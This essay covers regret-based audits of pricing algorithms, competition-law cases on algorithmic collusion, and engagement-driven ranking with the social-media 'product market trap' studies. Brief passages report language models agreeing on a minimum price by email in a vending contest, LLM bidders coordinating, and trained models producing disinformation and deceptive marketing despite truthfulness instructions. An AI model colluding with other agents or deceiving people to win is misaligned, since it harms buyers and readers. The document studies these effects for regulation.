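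The random seller would still fail the audit. In the simpler example, where the learner charged 0.50, the random seller could have earned almost 0.50 a round by charging slightly less, but it earned only 0.125. It has a good reason not to undercut constantly, because the learner would soon respond, but the audit doesn't account for this. To rule out such high prices, a regulator must require low calibrated regret from both sellers.

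Requiring both sellers to have low best-in-hindsight regret would not prevent prices above the competitive level. Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market in which one seller leads the other, a learning algorithm, to charge above the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds. Both earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, yet both end up with negligible best-in-hindsight regret.

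The learner is vulnerable because it ranks its options by their total past profit. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains how an opponent can exploit this. Suppose an option loses 1 a round for 1,000 rounds and then starts to gain 1 a round. A learner that ranks options by their totals will avoid it for almost another 1,000 rounds. A learner with low calibrated regret keeps a separate account for the rounds in which it used each option. When it switches to a new option, that option's account starts at zero, so the learner soon detects that the once-losing option would now earn more.

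Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that two programs that follow totals, selling identical goods, arrive at the competitive price. Such programs are therefore not collusive in themselves. The danger comes from a rival that exploits how they learn.

In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026), Hartline objects to calling this collusion, because collusion takes two sellers and only the random seller is behaving non-competitively. Buyers pay 0.74 whatever it is called. In *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, 2025), Collina said that such high prices can "kind of look reasonable from the outside". Hartline also warns that a regulator may struggle to distinguish a seller that manipulates its rival from one that naively fails to optimise, and concludes that regulation has to cover both.

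A regulator that banned programs from reacting to one another at all would miss the random seller, which never reacts to anything. The ban could also exclude good programs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that in some games, learners with low calibrated regret cannot avoid picking up useful information from the way their choices become linked. They built these games for the proof and concede that real markets may not resemble them, so the result counts more against a blanket ban than against a narrow one.

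### A cost that explains the price

The auditor usually doesn't know a seller's costs, so it assumes the cost most favourable to the seller. This makes the audit easier to pass, as the four-seller market shows. In the table, the true cost per unit is 1, and the last column gives the cost at which the price would be competitive.

| All four charge | Profit each misses per round | Buyers' loss compared with competition | Cost that would explain the price |
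|---|---|---|---|
| 1.331 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.63 | 0.026 | 0.29 | 1.30 |
| 2.054 | 0.154 | 0.66 | 1.75 |
| 3.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 2.75 |

If the regulator thinks a cost of 1.75 is plausible, sellers at the monopoly price have no regret. If it knows the cost is between 0.9 and 1.1, their regret falls only from 0.154 to about 0.12, so lowering r from 0.075 to 0.055 would be enough to fail them.

A seller can exploit this by entering a false cost into its program, which then charges more than is best for the true cost. But the same problem can arise without any lie. In the 2025 simulation, two Q-learning programs without memory knew their true costs of 0.1 and 0.2. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The lower-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006,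 that seller would fail the audit if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator thought 0.3 was possible.

The remedy is to investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry. Firms that sell pricing software could also log the costs their clients enter. Needing cost data makes the audit less appealing, since it was supposed to work from sales data alone. Sellers can also pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less, and cost records wouldn't reveal that.

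An auditor who can test the firms' programs directly may not need cost figures. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) record how each firm's frozen program responds to every combination of past prices, and map which combinations lead to which others. Among Q-learning programs, some features of this map, such as the number of combinations that lead directly to the resting point, were strongly correlated with the collusion index. But firms would have to give the auditor access to their programs, which the audit of records doesn't require.

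### What a pass leaves out

Missed profit is a poor guide to how much buyers lose. When all four sellers raise their price from 1.63 to 2.054, the profit each misses grows almost sixfold, while the buyers' loss a little more than doubles. With the limit r set at 0.075, sellers charging 1.63 have low enough regret to pass, although buyers lose 0.29 a round. A stricter limit would catch them, but it would require even more data and fail more of the honest programs that are still learning.

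A monopolist with a single product would also pass, because it has no rivals to undercut and its high price is the best reply to the market. A seller that charges too little also has regret. If all four sellers charge 1.20, each misses about 0.005 in profit a round, so they would fail under a very strict limit even though their low prices benefit buyers. The audit measures only how far a seller is from its own best reply, not how the price affects buyers, workers or later entrants. A regulator has to decide separately whether competitive pricing is good for the people it wants to protect.

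### Bids and rankings

The audit transfers fairly easily to auctions. Hartline's review describes a method, published by Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos in 2015, that replaces the seller's cost with the bidder's private value for the item. Suppose a bidder won 10% of auctions and paid an average of 0.05 per auction, while a higher bid would have won 30% at an average of 0.25 per auction. The higher bid would have been more profitable only if the item was worth more than 1.00 to the bidder. If it was worth 1.50, the bidder missed 0.10 in profit per auction.

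An auction platform knows the rules and everyone's bids, so it can often work out what any other bid would have won without running random experiments. But it also has to know roughly what the item is worth to the bidder, because a colluding bidder can pass the audit by appearing to value the item less. Even then, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that one bidder's record may not be enough to tell coordinated bidding from honest bidding, and they find that separate deployments of the same language model tend to bid alike.

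A program that ranks posts is harder to audit than a seller because the auditor must decide what counts as good performance. If the program occasionally shuffles posts at random and logs the probabilities, the auditor can estimate how other rankings would have performed on a chosen measure, such as clicks. A program that always picks the ranking with the most clicks has no regret in clicks, but this isn't evidence that it serves its users. Low regret is reassuring in a market because sellers who each pursue their own profit undercut one another, which benefits buyers. No similar argument connects a platform's success at holding attention with what its users want.

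An audit on users' behalf would require measuring, for enough randomly chosen rankings, how much users benefit, for example by asking them later which posts they were glad to have seen. It would also treat the available posts as fixed, as the price audit does with rivals' prices, so it would miss any harm from writers adapting to what the program promotes.

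## What competition law must prove

Under existing competition law, the main question is how the sellers arrived at their prices. No law requires them to pass an audit for missed profit. If the owners of the four coffee brands meet and agree to charge 2.054, they have broken the law in both the United States and the European Union, and an American court could send the people responsible to prison. If each owner's program instead arrives at 2.054 by reacting to the others' posted prices, the owners have probably broken no law, even though buyers lose the same 0.66 a round.

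### Agreements, concerted practices and parallel prices

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Courts take this to require an agreement of some kind, though it need not be written or even spoken. An agreement between competitors on prices is illegal per se, which means judges don't weigh its benefits against its harms. They do weigh them for most other agreements, under the rule of reason.

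European law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without going as far as an agreement. Firms may adapt intelligently to what rivals do or will probably do, but they may not use direct or indirect contact to remove uncertainty about each other's conduct. In *Eturas* (2016), the European Court of Justice applied this rule to travel agencies using the same Lithuanian booking software. The software had sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts, and then enforced the cap automatically. The Court held that judges could presume that an agency took part in a concerted practice if it knew of the message and did nothing to distance itself.

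Similar prices are not enough to prove an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, lists three kinds of additional evidence: a motive to fix prices, conduct that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances. The court concedes that the first two prove little when a few sellers can watch one another, because each may avoid cutting its price simply because it expects the others to match the cut. Calvano and colleagues' programs would have supplied the first two kinds of evidence, because they earned more at high prices and passed up the immediate gain from a cut, but they never communicated.

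An agreement on prices is illegal even if the sellers don't keep it. If a court attributed the models' emails in the vending-machine contest to the firms using them, the agreement on a $2.15 minimum would be price-fixing, even though Sol undercut it at once. Lee's market with Gemini and Claude sellers would probably be lawful because the sellers exchanged only posted prices, even though buyers did about as badly as under a joint monopoly.

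### Whether the line is in the right place

Donald Turner, a lawyer and economist who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of this line in 1962. He argued that a seller with few rivals can't sensibly ignore how they will react. A court that banned such pricing would have to order each seller to behave as if its rivals' reactions didn't matter, and it is hard to see how anyone could obey that order or check compliance with it. In the coffee market, the judge would have to act as a price regulator, telling each seller to charge 1.331 and revising the figure whenever costs or tastes changed.

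Kaplow objects in *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) that requiring proof of an agreement gives buyers the least protection in markets where coordinated pricing is most likely to succeed. Sellers who are few and can see one another's prices find it easiest to keep prices high without talking, so they leave the least evidence of an agreement. Sellers who have to meet and argue about prices are easier to catch, but their coordination is also more likely to fail.

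Kaplow also thinks a court could solve the problem of the impossible order by fining sellers afterwards instead of telling them what to charge. If a coffee seller had a one-in-four chance of being caught, a fine of more than 0.48 for each round at 2.054 would, on average, outweigh its extra profit of 0.12, and the seller would have its own reason to undercut.

The seller would still have to know which prices are safe. A court that overestimated competition or underestimated costs could fine honest firms. For example, 2.054 is the competitive price if each unit costs 1.75. Kaplow replies that courts already have to study costs, margins and market structure when they infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence. That is true, but requiring some sign of contact between the firms gives courts a safeguard against errors in that analysis.

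The economist Joseph Harrington accepts more of the traditional rule but would make an exception for software. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), he points out that courts look for communication partly because they can't observe a manager's pricing strategy. An authority can inspect a program's strategy, however, by reading the code or by feeding the program invented prices and recording what it charges. Harrington would prohibit pricing programs that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for lowering prices.

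The ban would catch a program with a deliberately written punishment rule. It would be harder to apply to learning programs because, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue, prices that are only returning to their usual level can look like punishment. It would miss programs that keep prices high without reacting, such as the random seller that exploits a rival's learning.

### Two hotel cases about the same software

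Cendyn Group sells software that recommends room prices to hotels. Guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued the company and its hotel clients, and two appeals courts reached opposite results. Neither court decided what the software did, because at that stage of a case judges take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decide whether they would amount to a violation.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the Las Vegas case. The guests had first claimed that the hotels agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices, but dropped that claim on appeal. Their remaining claim was that the hotels' separate licences from Cendyn, taken together, had raised prices.

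The judges saw no reason why buying advice from the same company would make hotels compete less. They imagined a research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late. Each hotel might then sell a later check-out and charge more for it, but it would still want to win the others' customers. The law doesn't require a hotel to ignore useful information just because its rivals have it too. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026.

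The Atlantic City guests alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, a claim the Las Vegas guests had dropped. In such a conspiracy, a company in the middle deals with each competitor, and the competitors also have an agreement with one another, which lawyers call the rim. The trial judge found no rim and dismissed the case. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on 29 July 2026.

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
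|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences together raised prices | Hotels agreed to fix prices through the software |
| Rivals' private data | No allegation that Cendyn shared or pooled it | Software processed each hotel's data along with its rivals' |
| Recommendations accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Overriding a price | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did it |
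| Hotels adopted the software | Over about a decade | Over 14 years |
| Result | Dismissed | Can proceed |

The guests alleged the same acceptance rate in both cases, so the rate can't explain the different results. It helped the Atlantic City guests only because they also alleged other facts that pointed to an agreement. If two hotels each accept 90% of an adviser's prices, they may have agreed to do so, or each may simply trust the adviser.

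Pooled private data matters more. A&O Shearman, in *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed*, identifies it as a significant variable in such cases. The Ninth Circuit wrote in a footnote that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information. The Third Circuit relied on the allegation that every hotel sent in its current prices and occupancy, knew that the others did too, and received recommendations based on the combined data.

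The trial judge and the appeals judges disagreed about whether the Atlantic City guests had alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data (Holland & Knight, 2026). The trial judge found no such claim, but the appeals judges found it in the words "along with" in the complaint. The appeals judges thought it unfair to demand more detail, since the guests couldn't know how secret software worked before they had a right to see the company's documents.

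*Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) describes a potential conflict between the Ninth and Third Circuits. The conflict may be smaller than the courts' results suggest. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the hotels had no agreement and considered whether the licences were illegal anyway, while the Third Circuit considered whether the facts could show an agreement. Both courts accept that an agreement among hotels to follow the software's prices would be illegal.

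They differ more in how they interpret a hotel's decision to charge more and fill fewer rooms. In Atlantic City, according to the complaint, the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% from 2017 to 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 at prices 25% higher, which implies about 19% more room revenue. Casino-hotels traditionally kept rooms cheap to attract gamblers, so an empty room also loses them gambling revenue. The Third Circuit inferred that each hotel would have cut its prices unless it knew the others wouldn't, and could "think of no other explanation".

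Other explanations are worth testing. One of the defendants, Hard Rock, opened in 2018 and presumably took guests from the rest, which would lower their occupancy, though it should also have put downward pressure on their prices. The hotels may also have decided separately to earn more of their profit from rooms. Rooms' share of the industry's revenue rose from 11% to 19% between 2017 and 2019, according to regulators' figures that the court cites, but higher room prices could be a cause of that rise as well as a result. When the Las Vegas guests alleged a similar change of strategy, the Ninth Circuit saw nothing anticompetitive in a firm trying to maximise its profit.

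The best evidence would be an estimate of how much one hotel would have gained if it alone had cut its prices, including the extra guests' spending on gambling. The case now returns to the trial court, where the guests will need evidence for their allegations.

The Third Circuit accepts that competitors don't conspire merely by using the same spreadsheet. It borrows a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. If a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing plans from every firm in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either. The test is good at detecting an algorithm that acts as a middleman, but it doesn't help with four separate programs that use only public prices, because they have no middleman.

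### What RealPage agreed to change

The same concern with private data shapes the American government's settlement with RealPage, the country's largest supplier of software for setting apartment rents. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that RealPage used landlords' confidential data, such as new leases and renewal offers, to recommend rents to their competitors. It also alleges that the software had "guardrails", rules that overrode its normal calculations in ways that tended to push rents up.

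RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Fortune (2025) reported. It accepted these main restrictions:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use only the landlord's own private data and public information, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on other landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation.
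- Any limit on how far a rent can move must apply equally to increases and decreases.

A court-appointed monitor will check compliance for three years. In May 2026, Perlman reported in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* that the government was defending the deal against criticism from a group that wants tougher enforcement. WSOC-TV reported that a judge had approved the deal and that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

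The law firm Taft, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, concludes that landlords can carry on mostly as before. That may understate the settlement's effect, since the software can no longer base a rent on what a neighbouring building privately charged last week. But landlords can still see advertised rents, and the simulated sellers in the pricing experiments needed only their rivals' posted prices. The rule about increases and decreases is more promising because it changes how the software moves prices, not only what data it uses. Finding out whether the settlement helps tenants would require comparing later rents in cities where many landlords use RealPage with rents in cities where few do.

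Landlords have settled separately. In March, a judge gave final approval to Greystar's deal with the federal government (Fowler, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*, 2026). In June, a judge approved a $7 million settlement between the landlord LivCor and nine states (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). Tenants' private lawsuits, combined before a federal judge in Tennessee, have reached settlement talks. The judge refused to let state attorneys general join the talks but will consider their objections (Law360, *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*).

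### Two state laws

California and New York have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software. California's took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law bans using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, which adds little to earlier law. It also bans coercing someone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends, even without an agreement among competitors.

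The law also makes it easier to begin a case. A plaintiff in California must allege a plausible conspiracy, but doesn't have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. This would help guests like those in Atlantic City, although they would still have to prove the conspiracy later.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. It applies to software that collects prices, occupancy or lease terms from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends rents or similar terms. The law treats landlords who set rents on such advice, knowingly or with reckless disregard, as having agreed not to compete. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts speech.

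Neither law requires proof that the data were private, so both are broader in that respect than the federal settlement. But both depend on something that competitors share. California's definition would be hard to apply if each of the four coffee sellers trained its own program on public prices, and New York's law doesn't cover coffee.

### Acting without an agreement

European law can also reach sellers who coordinate without contact through Article 102 of the EU's main treaty, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. Several firms can hold such a position together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (September 2026) include a section on collective dominance through tacit coordination. The Commission considers whether firms can reach common terms, monitor one another and deter cheating, and whether outside competitors or powerful customers could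 disrupt the arrangement.

Each coffee seller has a quarter of sales, and the Commission regards dominance by one firm as generally unlikely below a 40% market share. An authority would therefore have to show that the four sellers are dominant together. It might be able to show this if their programs punish price cuts, but the case would probably fail if the sellers have merely overlooked a profitable cut, because nothing would then deter them from making it.

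A price that is already high can also mislead the authority when it defines the market. A common test is whether a single owner of all the products could profitably raise their prices a little. The monopoly price for the four coffee brands is 2.054, so a single owner already charging that would gain nothing from a further rise. An investigator who started from that price could wrongly conclude that the four brands face strong competition from other drinks. The Commission warns against this mistake, known as the cellophane fallacy, and says the test must start from competitive prices.

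Collective dominance is not illegal in itself, so the authority must also find an abuse. The guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out competitors, and the coffee sellers haven't shut anyone out. Charging an excessive price can also be an abuse. The Commission says its principles for assessing dominance apply there too, but the guidelines don't explain when a price becomes excessive. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* reports that the Commission acknowledges it has rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, but warns that enforcement may still be justified, for instance where firms use algorithms.

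Britain's main competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), can act more directly, by investigating a whole market and changing how it works. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (March 2026) says that the regulator may be able to remedy coordination in this way without establishing that the firms reached any common understanding, tacit or explicit.

Similarly, in 2014 the CMA's predecessor found that the structure of the British cement market and the conduct of the main producers led to coordination and higher prices. It didn't need to prove a cartel. It ordered one producer to sell a cement plant, restricted the publication of recent market data, and stopped suppliers from sending customers general letters announcing price rises, through which producers had also signalled their intentions to one another.

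This approach largely avoids Turner's problem. The authority doesn't have to tell a firm to ignore its rivals, because it can change what the firm sees or how many rivals it has. In a market with pricing programs, it might limit how often prices can change or how quickly a program can respond. But the process is slow and only improves the market from then on. Buyers get no compensation for what they overpaid, and firms face no fine for it, whereas a firm in a British cartel can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover.

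In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. But in 1984 an appeals court overturned its order against pricing practices that four makers of a petrol additive had adopted independently.

### Margins at German petrol stations

The case for wider powers would be weak if programs kept prices high only in simulations. The CMA cites only two empirical studies that support concern about algorithmic collusion in real markets. One is Assad and colleagues' 2024 study of German petrol stations, which has unusually detailed data because the stations must report every price change to a public database.

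The database doesn't show which stations use pricing software, so the researchers inferred it. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a nearby rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time. Many of these shifts came in 2017, when such software became widely available in Germany.

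Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. For example, a station might buy it because local competition is changing. The researchers therefore used decisions at brand headquarters. If many of a brand's other stations had adopted the software, a station was more likely to adopt it too, for reasons that had little to do with its own neighbourhood.

Margins rose after adoption at stations with local competitors but not at stations without any. In areas with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted, and the increase was 28% in the 2020 version of the study. The 2024 version found the same pattern, and also found that margins in areas with three stations rose only if all three adopted. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre, a 28% increase would cost drivers a little over 2 cents more per litre.

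If the software raised margins by predicting demand better or cutting costs, the stations without competitors should have gained too. The result for pairs in which only one station adopted also counts against the idea that the software simply raises prices at each station that uses it. Both findings suggest that the effect comes from how competing programs respond to one another. In the 2020 version, margins in two-station areas began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit programs that learn slowly.

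Other explanations remain. A brand that introduced software may have changed its pricing policy at the same time. Decisions at headquarters would then affect margins directly, and the comparison would be misleading. The researchers may also have mistaken some other change, such as a new manager, for software, though random mistakes of this kind usually make an effect look smaller.

The study also can't establish whether anybody broke the law. A court would need to know whether two neighbouring stations used the same supplier, which might have pooled their data, or separate programs. If the programs were separate, the court would need to know whether they learned to punish price cuts or stopped looking for price cuts that would be profitable.

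### Faster prices as a defence

Firms that use pricing software can cite real benefits. The CMA lists lower costs, fewer human errors, easier entry for new firms and prices that respond faster to supply and demand. In the United States, these benefits are no defence once a plaintiff has proved an agreement to fix prices, but they matter under the rule of reason. They also matter in Europe, where a dominant firm that claims efficiencies must show that they are real, that consumers get a fair share of them, that its conduct was indispensable to achieving them, and that effective competition survives.

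Faster response to demand should have recognisable effects. Suppose a hotel with 100 rooms charges $120 every night, fills up on busy nights and sells 60 rooms on quiet ones. Software then cuts the quiet-night price to $90, which sells 90 rooms, and raises the busy-night price to $150, which still fills the hotel. Over one busy night and one quiet night, revenue rises from $19,200 to $23,100. Guests on busy nights pay more, but the hotel sells 190 rooms instead of 160.

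According to the complaint, revenue in Atlantic City rose while the hotels sold fewer rooms. Software that responds faster to demand doesn't easily explain that, because it should lower prices when rooms stay empty. An investigator could check how the recommendations changed after a period of weak bookings. RealPage's alleged guardrails would fail such a check, since they tended to move rents in one direction.

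The coffee market shows why consumers' share matters. If software saves each seller 0.10 a unit and the sellers compete, the price falls from 1.331 to about 1.232, so buyers receive nearly all of the saving. If the sellers charge the joint monopoly price, that price falls only from 2.054 to about 2.03. Even software that eliminated the entire unit cost of 1 would lower the monopoly price only to about 1.88, and buyers would still be about 0.5 a round worse off than under competition at the old cost.

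Most of the benefits of pricing software don't depend on rivals' private data. A hotel can tell from its own bookings that a night will be quiet. The Third Circuit accepts that hotels have good reasons to use such software but thinks they rarely have a legitimate reason to let competitors benefit from confidential data. New owners may have a better case for using other owners' data, because they lack records of their own. The RealPage settlement lets a landlord with less than two years of data use another owner's figures, but only from a different metropolitan area, where the two don't compete for tenants.

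Better forecasts can make high prices harder to sustain. The Third Circuit cites work by economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker (2019), who found that a firm that can predict when customers will pay the most is more tempted to undercut its rivals at those times. Whether a forecasting tool helps or harms buyers therefore depends partly on whether each firm uses its forecast to compete for those customers.

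## Content ranking that users keep using but would rather be without

A social media platform seldom learns which posts people were glad to have seen, so it ranks posts mostly by reactions it can record. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter (now X) ranked tweets in April 2023 using predictions of ten kinds of engagement with each one, such as replying, retweeting, or lingering on it for at least two minutes.

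Over time, such a model changes the posts that it has to rank:

1. The model predicts how each user will react to the available posts, and the platform shows the posts with the highest scores.
2. Users react, and the model learns from their reactions.
3. Writers notice which posts did well and produce more like them.
4. The model then ranks a pool of posts that its own earlier choices have altered.

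Suppose half of this week's 100 posts are angry, and angry posts draw slightly more replies. A feed that ranks posts by replies and has room for 50 may then show only the angry ones. Writers who want readers start writing angry posts, and next week 70 of the 100 posts are angry. By then, even a feed that shows the newest posts first has more angry posts in it.

Language models increasingly write the content that gets ranked. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for audiences in simulations. On social media, the trained models drew 7.5% more engagement and produced 188.6% more disinformation. In advertising, they made 6.3% more sales and used 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, they gained 4.9% more vote share and produced 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. These are relative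 changes, so disinformation on social media could have risen from 1% of posts to 2.9%, or from 10% to 29%.

A platform has good reason to keep a ranking model that raises engagement, and a writer who goes back to calm, accurate posts may lose readers to those who don't. Users seem free to end the pattern by leaving, but most stay. This is weaker evidence that they benefit than it would be in a market for coffee, because a student who leaves Instagram while all their friends remain may be worse off than if Instagram had never existed. A buyer who gives up coffee is no worse off than if nobody had ever sold it, so continuing to buy it is fair evidence of a benefit.

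### Leaving alone and leaving together

Let *u*(1) be a student's well-being when they use a platform that others also use, and *u*(0) their well-being when they stay away while others use it. Set their well-being in a world without the platform at zero. The usual measure of consumer surplus compares using the platform with staying away, which gives *u*(1) − *u*(0). The value of the platform's existence is just *u*(1). The two are equal only if people who stay away don't mind that others use it. The student is in a product market trap, using a product they would prefer did not exist, when

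*u*(0) < *u*(1) < 0.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both values among American college students. Their TikTok sample had 371 users and 336 non-users, and their Instagram sample had 235 users and 25 non-users. Users valued a four-week break from the platform in three situations:

1. They deactivate their own account while everyone else stays.
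2. They deactivate their account after the researchers have offered all the other participating students at their university money to do the same.
3. All participating students at their university deactivate their accounts, themselves included.

In the first two situations, students chose between keeping their account and leaving it for various sums. A computer would then draw an offer, and a student who had agreed to leave for less would receive the full offer. Asking for more than they needed therefore couldn't raise their payment, and it could make them miss a deal they wanted.

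In the third situation, one randomly chosen student would decide for everybody. Students first chose between everyone leaving and everyone staying, with no money involved. Those who wanted everyone to leave then chose again, this time with a payment if everyone stayed. A student who still chose for everyone to leave when staying came with $40 was giving up $40 to have everyone leave.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
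|---|---|---|
| Average payment users required to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment users required if others had also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Average amount non-users would pay for everyone to leave | $65 | $39 |
| Users willing to pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |
| Users who preferred a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |
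| All participants who preferred a world without it | 57% | 58% |

Four weeks of TikTok are worth $55 to the average user by the usual measure, but minus $24 by the measure that compares TikTok with its absence. The usual measure is higher because it includes relief at not being left out. Subtracting it from the other gives *u*(0) = −24 − 55 = −$79, the average user's loss from staying away while others remain. Non-users, who were already staying away, put their own loss at $65. This is somewhat smaller, which makes sense because people who mind being left out more are more likely to join.

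The result is weaker for Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the average user would pay $6 for everyone to leave, but the median user would need about $10 to accept it, and fewer than half would pay anything. Instagram's collective value is therefore negative for the average user but positive for the median user, while TikTok's is negative for both.

The TikTok averages also show what kind of trap this is. The table below gives the value of each situation to a student, assuming the campus is the student's whole social world.

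| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| The student uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| The student stays away | −$79 | $0 |

Using TikTok is the better choice in both columns, yet all the students would be better off if none of them used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier game with conventions A and B, agents who moved together would stay where they had moved, but students who agreed to leave TikTok together would each be tempted to go back. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that being one of the few with access to new trends may itself be attractive. A joint exit would therefore need some means of enforcement.

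### Fear of missing out and habit

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked Instagram and TikTok users who preferred a world without the platform why they still used it. Among the Instagram users, 76% mentioned fear of missing out. Among the TikTok users, 40% did, while 33% mentioned addiction and 31% entertainment. These answers fit the trap better for Instagram than for TikTok, although the dollar values fit it better for TikTok.

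Addiction is a different problem, because a person could overuse an app even if nobody else had it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), in *Digital addiction*, note that many people report spending more time on social media than they would prefer. According to the Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026), they estimate that addiction drives about a third of social media use. A time limit on their own phone can help a person who is addicted, but it makes things worse for someone who fears missing out unless their friends have one too.

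An earlier version of the trap study, from 2023, suggests that many students have the first problem. Users ranked three outcomes: leaving alone, everyone at their university leaving, and nobody leaving. The most popular first choice was for everyone to leave (39% on TikTok and 49% on Instagram). But 35% of TikTok users and 30% of Instagram users most wanted to leave alone, which they could have done that day for free. Either habit kept them on the app, or survey answers about quitting are a poor guide to what people want.

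### How much weight the dollar figures can bear

The joint exit was close to hypothetical. The researchers would carry it out only if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university. Their recruitment panel covered about 7% of students at the colleges in the sample, and they never reached two thirds anywhere. Participants in the Instagram study still put the chance of reaching that threshold at 45% on average, and Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may come close to deception. In the study's public registry entry, Bursztyn (2025) calls the surveys "hypothetical-valuation" designs, with a lottery to choose students for individual deactivation.

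A student who never expects to pay could give a negative answer just to express disapproval of TikTok. Two checks reduce this concern. Students who thought the joint exit was more likely were no less negative about the platform. And when the researchers asked other students the same questions about map apps, the average value they placed on the apps' existence was well above zero, and only 5% preferred a world without them. General hostility to technology companies would have lowered the average value for map apps too.

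The scales also differed, because students could give the platform a negative value when choosing for everyone but not when choosing only for themselves. To test whether this explained the change of sign, the researchers assumed that every student who had required no payment to leave by themselves would have paid $210 to leave. Even under that assumption, students required an average payment of $38 to leave TikTok and $19 to leave Instagram.

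The sample limits how far the results can be generalized. The participants were about 21 years old, and 72% of the users were women. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to join the deactivation study. Among the Instagram users who declined, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47%, which is still high for a product that people use voluntarily. Older adults may fear missing out less, so applying the figures to them would require a new study.

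It is also easy to understate how much a platform is worth to the people who get a lot from it. Students who used TikTok daily required $23 more to leave while others stayed than less frequent users did. The study recorded any value above $200 as $210, so a student who would lose $5,000 by being away from their audience would count for $210. Two such creators among the 371 TikTok users would bring the true average above zero, but they would hardly change the finding that 60% of users would pay for everyone to leave. An assessor who adds up dollar values and one who counts users could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same students. Neither would have counted advertisers, the platform's owners or creators who aren't students.

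Bursztyn and colleagues reject a general ban for adults, partly because many users benefit. They prefer measures that target features that make non-users worse off. For example, TikTok hides video comments from people without an account, and X hides full threads from them. Such features can increase demand without improving the product. The researchers also propose voluntary group breaks. Some of them founded Nomo, a company that organises these breaks, so they have a commercial interest in that remedy.

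The experiment compared having a platform with not having it, and didn't vary how the platform ranked posts. Product market traps don't require a ranking algorithm. In the 2023 version's survey of American consumers, 44% of people who had bought luxury brands such as Gucci or Rolex for themselves preferred a world without any such brands.

### What users click on and what they say they want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking by having 806 American users install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated both sets in mixed order. The comparison controls for whom people follow, so it can separate the algorithm's choices from the users' own.

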